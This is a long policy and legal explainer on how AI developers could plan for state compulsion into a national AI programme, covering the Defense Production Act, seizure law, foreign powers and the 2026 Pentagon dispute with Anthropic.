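# How AI companies can plan for being forced into a Manhattan Project-style national AI programme

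## What a forced national AI programme would mean

A national AI programme is a state-directed effort to build the most advanced AI for national security. The usual template is the Manhattan Project, the US effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States has no such programme for AI. Private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable American models and decide when to release them. If the government thought this work too important to leave to companies, it could hire them, buy stakes in them or compel them to take part. Compulsion may come with a short deadline, so a company that wants to give a considered response has to prepare it beforehand.

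Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have several things a state could want. One is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and because weights are files, a state could copy them quickly. Computing power requires bulkier hardware, much of which developers rent from cloud companies, so a government would have to deal with those companies separately. A state could also want the staff and their unpublished knowledge, such as how to prepare data and why certain training runs fail. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that a frontier lab, unlike a steel mill, doesn't work to a fixed recipe, and that much of what makes it valuable is tacit knowledge. If that is right, a state that took the weights but lost the staff would have the current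 model but would probably struggle to develop the next one.

### Degrees of state control

Arranged roughly by how much of the company the state reaches, the possibilities run like this:

1. An ordinary contract. The developer sells a service on terms it has negotiated, and it can decline. OpenAI describes its 2026 agreement with the Defense Department in this way. A developer asked on X whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the department access to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. Katherine Mulligan, who heads its national security partnerships, said no: "We control which models we deploy", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

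2. Priority access. The state sees new models early, or its orders go to the front of the queue. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. The review is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Trump had dropped an earlier version with a 90-day window hours before he was due to sign it, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks telephoned to object, R&D World reported.

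3. Compelled removal of restrictions. The company keeps its weights and its customers, but the state orders it to lift limits on how officials may use the model. The Defense Department threatened Anthropic with this in February 2026. It pointed to the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president direct private production for national defence.

4. Part-ownership. The state takes shares. By a count from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Trump administration already holds stakes of some kind in 20 companies, the chipmaker Intel among them, though Fortune (2026) notes that others contest the figure.

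5. Soft nationalisation. Orders, contracts, oversight and part-ownership together give the state control of a company's work, without a takeover. The mortgage financiers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are a precedent from outside AI. In 2008 a federal regulator took charge of both, replaced their chief executives and left their shares trading.

6. One centralised programme. The state brings the leading companies' researchers and chips together under its own direction. The Manhattan Project is the example, and AI has none so far.

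The order is approximate because owning a company is different from controlling it. The government took its Intel shares without a seat on the board. The power to order a developer to switch off its safeguards would give the government far more say over what the model does, even if it owned no shares in the company. "Nationalisation" strictly means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, so the word is a poor guide to how worried a developer should be.

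### Where persuasion ends and coercion begins

Coercion is pressure that works by legal compulsion or threatened harm rather than payment or persuasion. A workable test is whether the government would make the company worse off for refusing. If it would, it has made a threat, but if refusal would leave the company where it stood before the government called, it has made an offer, however large. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew the line in much this way in a 1969 essay. The difficulty has always been deciding what baseline to use when judging whether the company is worse off.

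Suppose the Defense Department offers a developer $500 million for a model without usage limits, and an official adds that companies that decline may be designated a supply-chain risk, which would bar them from some or all defence work. The money alone is persuasion, even though the developer loses it by declining, because nobody owes the developer a contract. The threat of designation makes the package coercive, however generous the fee, because designation would cut into business the developer already has, including sales to other defence contractors. The developer might still have signed for the money alone. Its board can find out by asking whether it would accept the same terms without the threat.

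Actual cases are less clear, since a threat to one company can influence another. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon while the government was punishing Anthropic. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said nobody had threatened his company and called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". Asked whether he worried that OpenAI could receive the same designation as Anthropic in a later dispute, he replied "Yes, I am", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*.

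By Altman's account, the deal was reached through persuasion rather than coercion. But once a government has punished one company for refusing, it hardly needs to mention the punishment to the next. A developer writing a plan would probably do better to treat a request as coercive whenever the people making it can punish refusal and have recently punished a similar refusal. This will sometimes mean treating an innocent request as coercive, but the developer would lose little by taking some legal advice and keeping a careful note of the meeting.

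If the government owned part of a company, the directors would also have to work out whether it was making a request as an investor or as a government. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that a president could press such a company to serve political goals and call it stewardship of the public's investment.

### How the Manhattan Project enlisted private firms

The Army ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, but companies built and operated most of its factories. The chemical manufacturer DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

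DuPont had not looked for the work. Critics had called it a merchant of death for its profits from the First World War, and its managers doubted that the process would succeed. It accepted a contract that paid its costs plus a fee of one dollar, gave up any claim to patents, and said it wanted to leave the field once the war ended. In return, the government covered it against losses and legal claims, a risk that no insurer could have priced without learning the secret. Groves recalled in his memoirs that the papers describing the contract lay face down on the table when DuPont's directors approved it, and that none of them turned the papers over, though they were free to.

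By the test above, this was mostly persuasion. Groves appealed to patriotism, and DuPont won terms it cared about. Still, the country was at war, and a 1940 statute let the president take over plants whose owners refused defence orders, as DuPont's managers must have known.

Advocates of a national AI programme want it to work through contracts with private companies. Michael Kuiken, a member of the congressional commission that proposed one, told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", as with the bomb and the moon landings. The comparison holds insofar as the state again wants something it cannot make without the skills of private firms, which gives those firms some bargaining power.

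The Manhattan Project is a much weaker analogy for what the state would ask of AI companies. DuPont lent its engineers to a job outside its normal trade, then went back to making chemicals and nylon. A frontier developer has no other trade to go back to, because building models is its business. Washington paid for the bomb, whereas private investors have paid for frontier AI and would expect compensation. The Manhattan Project also had a clear test of success, which was whether the device exploded, but there is no agreed test for when an AGI project is finished.

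The political scientist Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison useful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually contribute to vast harm. But the harm from a released model comes later, through what its users do with it, and nuclear weapons are never released to the public. Groves could confine the bomb to fenced sites, but a government taking over AI development in 2026 would start with capable models already in general use.

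### The idea since 2024

The current discussion dates from 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in a long essay that the US government would launch its own AGI project. That August, *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis, replied that a single consolidated project was unlikely. It argued that the industry already had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and that policymakers would fear that a takeover might end the country's technical lead. It predicted that they would start with milder measures and add more as their security concerns grew, with total nationalisation as a last resort.

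The essay sets out thirteen groups of such tools, each ranging from light to heavy. Oversight, for instance, starts with monitoring and ends with government liaisons stationed permanently inside the lab, as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. Management starts with official advisers and ends with state-appointed executives. A government could therefore take control of a developer without any single step looking like a takeover. Cheng expected the boundary between regulation and nationalisation to become hazy, so a developer that waits for an unmistakable seizure before acting on its plan could act too late.

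In November of the same year, the idea gained official backing when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. This combines ordinary contracts with priority access, which is far less than the name suggests. The recommendation doesn't mention taking over companies, and Kuiken said the commissioners left the design to the executive branch. The label still stuck, and by February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race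 "Manhattan Project 2".

In early 2026, discussion shifted from speed to control. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, spoke at a summit held by the investment firm a16z. He said, in much cruder language, that an industry that planned to take everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused the military was heading for the nationalisation of its technology. Musk replied "Good point", Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory. Neither Karp's remark nor Altman's is good evidence of what the government intends. Karp sells software to the military and was criticising companies that hesitated to do the same, and Altman was answering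 questions from the public a few days after signing a defence deal.

The fullest journalistic treatment was Wong and Shroff's article in The Atlantic that April. *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* reported that several senators had proposed bills telling federal agencies to study "potential nationalization". According to a summary in Claw Times, Wong and Shroff concluded from about a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars that full seizure, with top researchers working in secure Pentagon rooms and computing power under military control, is very unlikely. This is partly because the Constitution requires compensation and the companies are together worth trillions. They thought three intermediate outcomes more realistic: regulation like that of electricity companies, soft nationalisation, and emergency powers if AI displaced much of the workforce.

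Some writers think soft nationalisation has already begun. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the United States is on that path and cites President Biden's 2023 order, which used the Defense Production Act to impose duties on developers of powerful models. The summary of the Atlantic article mentions the retired head of the National Security Agency who sits on OpenAI's board. Both examples stretch the term. Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, was a form of oversight, and OpenAI chose its director itself.

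Part-ownership has moved further, at least as a proposal. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump said his team would look into giving the public a share of AI companies, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half. It adds that no legal mechanism existed for either. By July Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each hand over 5 per cent, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Companies may like the idea because a small public stake could serve as what Tech Policy Press called "political insurance" against demands for a larger one. Such demands continued in October, when *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for outright public ownership.

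### What a contingency plan contains

A contingency plan is a set of decisions made in advance, and here it has four parts. Triggers are the events or findings that set part of the plan in motion. Responses are the actions the company will take for each trigger. Decision-makers are the people entitled to choose among the responses. Preparations are what must already be in place for the company to carry out a response.

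For example, a federal agency might demand in writing the weights of an unreleased model. The company might comply under protest, which means obeying the order while asking a court to strike it down. The plan would specify whether the chief executive can choose that response alone or needs the board's approval. Preparations would include lawyers who know the relevant statutes, a draft court filing, and a secure way to hand over the weights so that no other government obtains a copy.

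No frontier developer appears to have published a plan for being forced into a national AI programme, but several have published related policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI testing organisation METR, counts twelve companies with written policies for severe risks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies cover how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, protects them from theft and holds itself to account. They address dangers from the model itself and from thieves, but not a lawful order from the company's own government.

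Developers have also published views on what governments should do. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's framework, found the framework most detailed on preemption (federal law overriding state laws) and much vaguer about how to measure danger or who would assess it. A company can sincerely hold such views and still not have decided how to respond if a government sets rules the company considers dangerous.

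Companies may well have private plans. Wong and Shroff found that lawyers for the largest AI firms were following the nationalisation debate, and a company has an obvious reason not to publish the point at which it would give in to the government. But employees, investors and customers cannot rely on a plan they have never seen, and nobody outside the company can check whether it would work.

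## The legal powers a government could use

US presidents have little power to command private firms without a statute, so officials need one to force an unwilling developer to cooperate. Many statutes let officials stop a developer from doing something, such as sending its model abroad or selling it to a federal agency, but far fewer let them make it do something. The broadest law for compelling action is the Defense Production Act, the basis of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to Anthropic.

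### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Three of the seven original parts survive, and Title I is the one that lets the government compel companies to work for it.

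Officials mostly use Title I of the Defense Production Act for its power to make a company perform a defence contract ahead of its other work. The president holds this power but has delegated it to the Commerce Department for most industrial goods and services. Under Commerce's priorities system, the Defense Department can rate an order DX, the top rating, or DO, which ranks below DX but above all unrated work. A supplier must put the same rating on whatever it has to buy to fill the order, so the rating on an order for an AI model would also apply to the cloud company that supplies the chips. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) describes the effect for AI as priority access to the same product everyone else gets. He considers this authority well established, and the government already uses it to buy software.

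The president can also require a company to accept a contract it doesn't want, if he finds it capable of the work. Lawyers disagree about how far this power goes. Agencies including the Department of Homeland Security believe they can make a company supply things it doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that they can't, because Congress would have had to grant such a power clearly and did not do so.

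Finally, Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, and both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Baker found that officials had otherwise hardly used it since the 1950s. The power to set conditions matters for AI because those conditions could cover how the government may use a model.

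A company that receives a rated order must normally accept it. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, or much less in an emergency, and it must explain any refusal in writing. The Commerce Department's regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, lists the grounds for refusing. Three of them could help a frontier developer:

- The buyer won't meet the seller's regularly established terms of sale or payment. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms.
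- The order is for an item the company doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. This could cover a specially retrained model.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. This could cover an unreleased model that staff use internally.

These grounds are weaker than they look, because the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept anyway. The company must also treat its customers alike, so if it has already waived its usage policy for one large customer, it would struggle to convince the Pentagon that the policy is a standard term.

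Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but its executives would personally risk prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that still refused would be in contempt. The act protects a company that complies from liability to customers whose orders it had to delay.

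Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the president can't use it to assign people to jobs. He also can't use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise cause serious hardship to civilian buyers. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. He thinks a demand is harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

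### Information and money under the same act

Title VII lets the president collect information by requiring reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony. Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers report on their training runs, their safety test results and how they protected model weights. Developers could still build and sell what they liked, so Rozenshtein calls Hegseth's threat to use Title I an enormous escalation. He also thinks Biden's order made it harder for a developer to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all, though it did little to establish that any particular demand is lawful.

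Another Title VII provision allows the government to arrange voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. This could be more useful than compulsion for getting rival developers to pool their research in a national programme.

Title III provides money through loans, purchases and subsidies, which no one is obliged to accept. The Defense Department has also used it to buy shares. In July 2025 MP Materials, a rare-earths miner, announced that the department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which could make the department its largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) points out that the section used for the purchase doesn't explicitly authorise equity investments.

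### The December 2026 expiry and H.R. 7688

As of 8 December 2026, most of the act is due to expire on 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August for a stopgap budget, moved the expiry date back from 30 September. The budget became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Later that month, Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, also gave December as the expiry date and reported Trump's view that existing law was enough to rein in dangerous AI. Experts warned that nobody had tested such tools on frontier models.

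Congress may well extend the act again, but it was leaving the decision late. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators had no deal on the next budget by the morning of 7 December. The following day's proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would fund most agencies until 19 March 2027. The September budget, published in the Congressional Record as the *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027*, had a division for renewing expiring laws. The new proposal has no division of that name, though an extension of the act could come under "Other Matters" or "Miscellaneous".

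An AI developer shouldn't rely on a lapse in the Defense Production Act. The act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, and Congress revived it each time. Its protection from liability and its provision for voluntary agreements never expire. Still, a company that receives an order should check whether the power behind it was in force when officials issued it.

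H.R. 7688, the longer-term proposal, would extend the act to September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would be a modest restraint, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force.

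The restraint may be narrower still, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, puts the emergency condition in the subsection about controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. On a literal reading, the condition might not apply to an order directed at one developer.

Other changes in the introduced bill would matter more to a developer. The bill would raise the maximum fine under Title I to $100,000 and let agencies waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. Those regulations might include the grounds for refusal in § 700.13. Anyone challenging an action under the act could sue only in the federal appeals court in Washington, so a company could no longer ask a local trial judge for an emergency order and would have to argue its case before a court that doesn't normally hear witnesses.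 The bill would also stop the government from using the act to acquire shares that would bring its stake in a company to 15 per cent or more.

### Powers that restrict a company

Several other federal laws let the government restrict a developer without making it build anything. They can still serve as threats.

| Law | Who decides | What a developer could face | Maximum criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
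| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Commerce Department | A licence requirement for sending weights or technical knowledge abroad | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | President, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat | A ban on transactions involving foreign interests | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Defense secretary or head of a military department | Exclusion from contracts for national security systems | None |
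| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Head of any executive agency | Exclusion from that agency's technology purchases | None |
| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Commissioner for Patents, at a defence agency's request | An order to keep an invention secret | $10,000 and two years in prison |
| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Energy Department, for nuclear weapons information | A duty of secrecy from the moment the information exists | Life in prison, for disclosure meant to harm the country |

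Export controls can take effect quickly. The Commerce Department can notify a single company by letter that a product now needs an export licence, as it did to Nvidia in April 2025 over a chip designed for China. In January 2025 the department placed export controls on the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. Four months later it announced that it would withdraw that rule, but it could issue a similar one.

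The controls also apply inside the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export to that person's country, unless the employee has permanent residence or asylum. Frontier developers employ many researchers from abroad, so a licence requirement on training methods could force a company to remove some of its staff from their projects immediately. The company could do little to challenge this in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

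The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers transactions and property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A president could use it to cut a developer off from foreign customers, investors or suppliers, but it does not cover a purely domestic refusal to serve the Pentagon. A president might argue that a developer's foreign shareholders bring it under the act, but that would stretch the law a long way. The act also exempts the exchange of information and informational materials. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and a developer would surely argue that it covers model weights too.

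The two supply-chain statutes concern what the government buys. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, while § 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate the technology an agency buys. The wider wording of § 4713 would be easier to apply to an American company that no foreign power controls. But § 4713 normally gives the company 30 days to respond, though an agency can act first in urgent cases, and lets the company challenge the decision in the Washington appeals court. Section 3252 requires officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and lets them limit disclosure of their reasons in ways that also limit review. Neither statute forbids defence contractors from using the company's products in unrelated commercial work. Rozenshtein observes that a government can't easily call a company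 a supply-chain risk while claiming that its technology is essential to national defence.

Current law gives a government only patchy powers to keep AI research secret. Under an executive order, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, which leaves out research that a company funds itself. Invention secrecy orders do little to fill this gap, because they mainly affect inventions for which someone has sought a patent, and developers tend to keep their training methods as trade secrets instead.

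The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by statute, whoever discovers it, and lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case when others published similar material. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, under which a researcher might commit a crime by describing her own discovery to a colleague without clearance. Congress passed the nuclear law when the field was new and the government already employed most of the experts and owned the facilities. AI researchers have published their methods for decades, and an AI law would face a much stronger challenge under the First Amendment.

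### Why outright seizure is harder

In April 1952, when a strike was about to halt steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress had rejected a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947.

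At the time of the case, Title II of the Defense Production Act let the president requisition property for national defence, but the government admitted it hadn't met the conditions for doing so. Title II lapsed in 1953 and Congress has never restored it. That history would weaken a president's legal case for seizing an AI company on his own authority, because a court could infer that Congress had decided presidents should no longer have that power.

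The selective service law still contains an older provision, descended from the 1940 statute that was in force when DuPont took on its plutonium work. It lets the president order articles or materials for the armed forces and, if the owner of a plant refuses, take possession of the plant. A company that refuses also commits a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison. The provision applies only to things whose purchase Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic programme, and it refers to plants, mines and other facilities. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre is a facility and a model is an article. That argument is unlikely to succeed, especially for a general-purpose model that millions of civilians already use, but a developer's lawyers shouldn't assume that no seizure statute exists.

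The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the market value, for any property it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this includes trade secrets. Even a temporary takeover of a frontier developer could be expensive, because its customers can quickly switch to a competitor and the government might have to compensate it for losing them. The Army occupied a commercial laundry during the Second World War, and the Court ruled in 1949 that the owner was entitled to compensation for the customers it lost as well as for the use of the building.

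Having to pay compensation makes seizure expensive but rarely prevents it. If Congress has authorised a taking, the owner's usual remedy is to sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, which can take years, and the government keeps the property in the meantime. Shareholders might eventually recover most of their losses, but no payment would make up for the company's loss of control over how officials used the model.

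### Four demands on one developer

Suppose a developer sells the Defense Department access to a model under a contract that forbids using it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Officials make four demands, each going further than the last.

The department first asks for guaranteed capacity at busy times, on the existing terms, even if other customers have to wait. A priority order under Title I covers exactly this kind of request, and the government would almost certainly win a dispute over it. The developer could say that it can't deliver by the requested date, but it would then have to offer the earliest date it can manage.

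Officials could next demand the same model without the contract's restrictions. Rozenshtein expects the government to argue that this is an existing product on different terms, since the weights and capabilities are unchanged. He expects the developer to respond that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

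The Commerce Department's regulations make that less clear. Officials may use allocation only when priority orders can't meet defence needs or would severely disrupt normal supply, and they are supposed to spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers. A dispute over terms isn't a shortage, and it isn't obviously equitable to target one developer. The department could rewrite the regulations, but doing so during a dispute would give the developer another argument in court. The government would have about an even chance of winning, perhaps slightly better because judges tend to defer to it on defence.

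The third demand is for retraining, so that the model no longer declines the forbidden tasks. The government's best textual argument is that the act defines services to include developing a critical technology item. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product, which Baker finds no clear authority to compel, and the developer could refuse the order on the grounds that it doesn't perform that service. It could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices, so an order to remove the model's safeguards would compel the company to express values it rejects. The courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects those choices. The nearest precedent, the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, arose under a weaker statute. The developer would probably win this dispute, but it could be less confident of winning than in a dispute over a seizure.

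Government demands for a developer's weights and for its staff need separate treatment. For the weights, the government could argue that the Defense Production Act defines materials to include products and some technical information, and that it wants only a copy, which would leave the developer with its own. The developer would reply that it has never supplied its weights to anyone, and that an order to hand them over amounts to requisition, which Congress stopped authorising in 1953. The developer's argument seems stronger, although it would be weaker if the company had published some of its weights or installed them on government machines. If a court upheld the order, the developer would have a claim for compensation.

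The government has almost no legal power over the staff. Title I excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. A compelled contract would bind the company, but its researchers could resign the next day, so officials would have to persuade them to stay. If jhallard is right about tacit knowledge, these researchers are the resource a national programme would most need and the one American law gives it the least power to compel.

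In practice, the developer is in a worse position than these odds suggest. Disobedience is a crime, so Rozenshtein thinks the developer would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Baker also notes that officials can sometimes get what they want merely because a power might exist.

### Powers in China, Britain and the European Union

China's government can compel an AI developer to help the state. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and another article lets intelligence agencies request that help directly. Once the national legislature's standing committee has decided on mobilisation, the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 also lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, and require men aged 18 to 60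 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defence service. This would give the state a power over AI researchers that an American president lacks.

Informal pressure probably matters more to a Chinese company than the text of these laws. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, has argued that foreigners make too much of the intelligence law, since the party-state doesn't depend on it to get its way. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some employees of the developer DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Neither measure needed a declaration of mobilisation, and a Chinese developer has no realistic prospect of overturning such a measure in court.

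Britain can normally only restrict what AI companies do. Its National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government before they acquire more than a quarter of a company doing sensitive AI work in Britain. Ministers can block the purchase, attach conditions or unwind it, and can also intervene when someone acquires an asset such as a licence to use intellectual property. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. But these powers depend on a transaction, so ministers have nothing to review if nobody is acquiring a developer or its assets. In principle the act could complicate a takeover by the US government, which might need British approval to buy a large stake in a developer with a laboratory in London.

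In an emergency, British ministers could do much more under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make regulations that requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, and require people or companies to carry out particular functions. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or involve war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, they expire after 30 days unless the government makes them again, and they can't impose military service or ban strikes. No government has ever used this power, even during the pandemic. Ministers could use it to seize computers or model weights for a short time, but it would be a poor basis for a research programme lasting years.

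The European Union can restrict an AI developer but can't force it to work for a government programme. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, test a general-purpose model, and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. For computer chips, the European Chips Act lets the Commission require certain favoured factories to put crisis orders first, somewhat like an American priority order. The EU has no equivalent power over AI models, and its treaties leave national security to the member states.

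Member states have their own powers, so what a European developer can be forced to do also depends on the law of its home country. Since a 2023 revision, France's defence code has allowed the cabinet to requisition any person, company, property or service needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to the life of the nation. Mistral, the best-known French developer, is based in Paris, so on paper the French government can demand more of it than the US government can demand of OpenAI or Anthropic.

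## What the US government did to Anthropic in 2026

The US government used two legal powers against Anthropic in 2026 and threatened to use a third. In February the Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War) threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against the company. It then excluded Anthropic from military work as a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone.

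The Pentagon wanted to use an existing model without restrictions, and the Commerce Department said it was worried about security. Neither episode was an attempt to create a national AI programme, but they are the best evidence so far of how American officials coerce a frontier developer and how long the developer has to respond.

### A contract with two red lines

Relations started well. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. The Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's later ruling on the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

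The version of Claude for national security users came with looser terms than the commercial one. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. These two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Once the model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic couldn't alter it, shut it down or see what officials asked it to do.

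In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

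By then the mistrust had grown because of a military raid on 3 January, in which US forces used Claude through Anthropic's partner Palantir and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials said Anthropic later raised concerns with Palantir about this use of Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reports that Amodei denied this and said the two companies had only had standard operating conversations. The public record doesn't confirm either version, but Judge Lin found it undisputed that, before the department took any action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to how the department had used Claude in the raid.

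### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February, with the Pentagon's top lawyer in the room. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

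Rozenshtein pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other. But the Pentagon did depend on Claude, which was then the only model in its classified systems. A defence official told Axios before the meeting, "We need them and we need them now."

Amodei publicly refused on Thursday, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

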